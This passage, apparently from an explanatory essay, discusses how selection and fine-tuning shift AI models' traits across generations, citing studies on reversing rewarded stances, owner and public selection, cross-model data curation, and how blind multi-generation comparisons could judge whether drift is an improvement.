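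Developers can also change which traits they reward. In the toy model, reversing the reward for five generations would bring the trait from 75% back to 20%. Real reversals may be harder. In experiments by Bhatia and colleagues, DPO readily strengthened a stance the model already held, but moved the model only part of the way towards a stance it rarely expressed. New fine-tuning data would probably work faster, because fine-tuning on WildChat and Alpaca quickly changed the models' stances.

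This power can itself cause drift. *The Alignment Game* (2025) models how an AI model's outputs change as its owner and the public repeatedly select among them. The outputs settle on a narrow consensus, a bland compromise or the owner's preferences, depending on how far the owner's and the public's preferences overlap. The analysis assumes that preferences never change, so it doesn't cover an owner that revises its guidelines.

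Competition between model families could preserve different values, provided the families don't train too heavily on one another's text. In *When and How Human Curation Backfires*, Zhang, Wei and Zhang (2026) paired an image generator whose users liked warm colours with one whose users liked cool colours. Half of each model's data was real. Using more selected data for the warm-colour model made it better at pleasing its own users when at most 30% of its synthetic data came from the other model, but worse when that share was higher. A developer could therefore collect more human choices and still end up with a model that pleases its users less, if many of those choices were about a rival's outputs.

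### When is drift an improvement?

Drift can be good, since keeping every trait at its original level would preserve faults as well as virtues. If the trait in the toy model were checking one's arithmetic, a rise from 20% to 75% would be an improvement. Ferbach and colleagues prove that selection raises the reward, so if the reward reflects what people want, later generations will serve them better on average. Roe and colleagues also cite work in which training on a model's own outputs improved their quality.

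The reward model can't show whether the change is good, because its score rises either way. In a fairer test, people who neither supplied the training rankings nor saw much of the models' writing would compare answers from several generations without knowing which generation wrote each one. The results would need to cover separate groups as well as the average, because the average could improve even if a minority lost the only answers it wanted.
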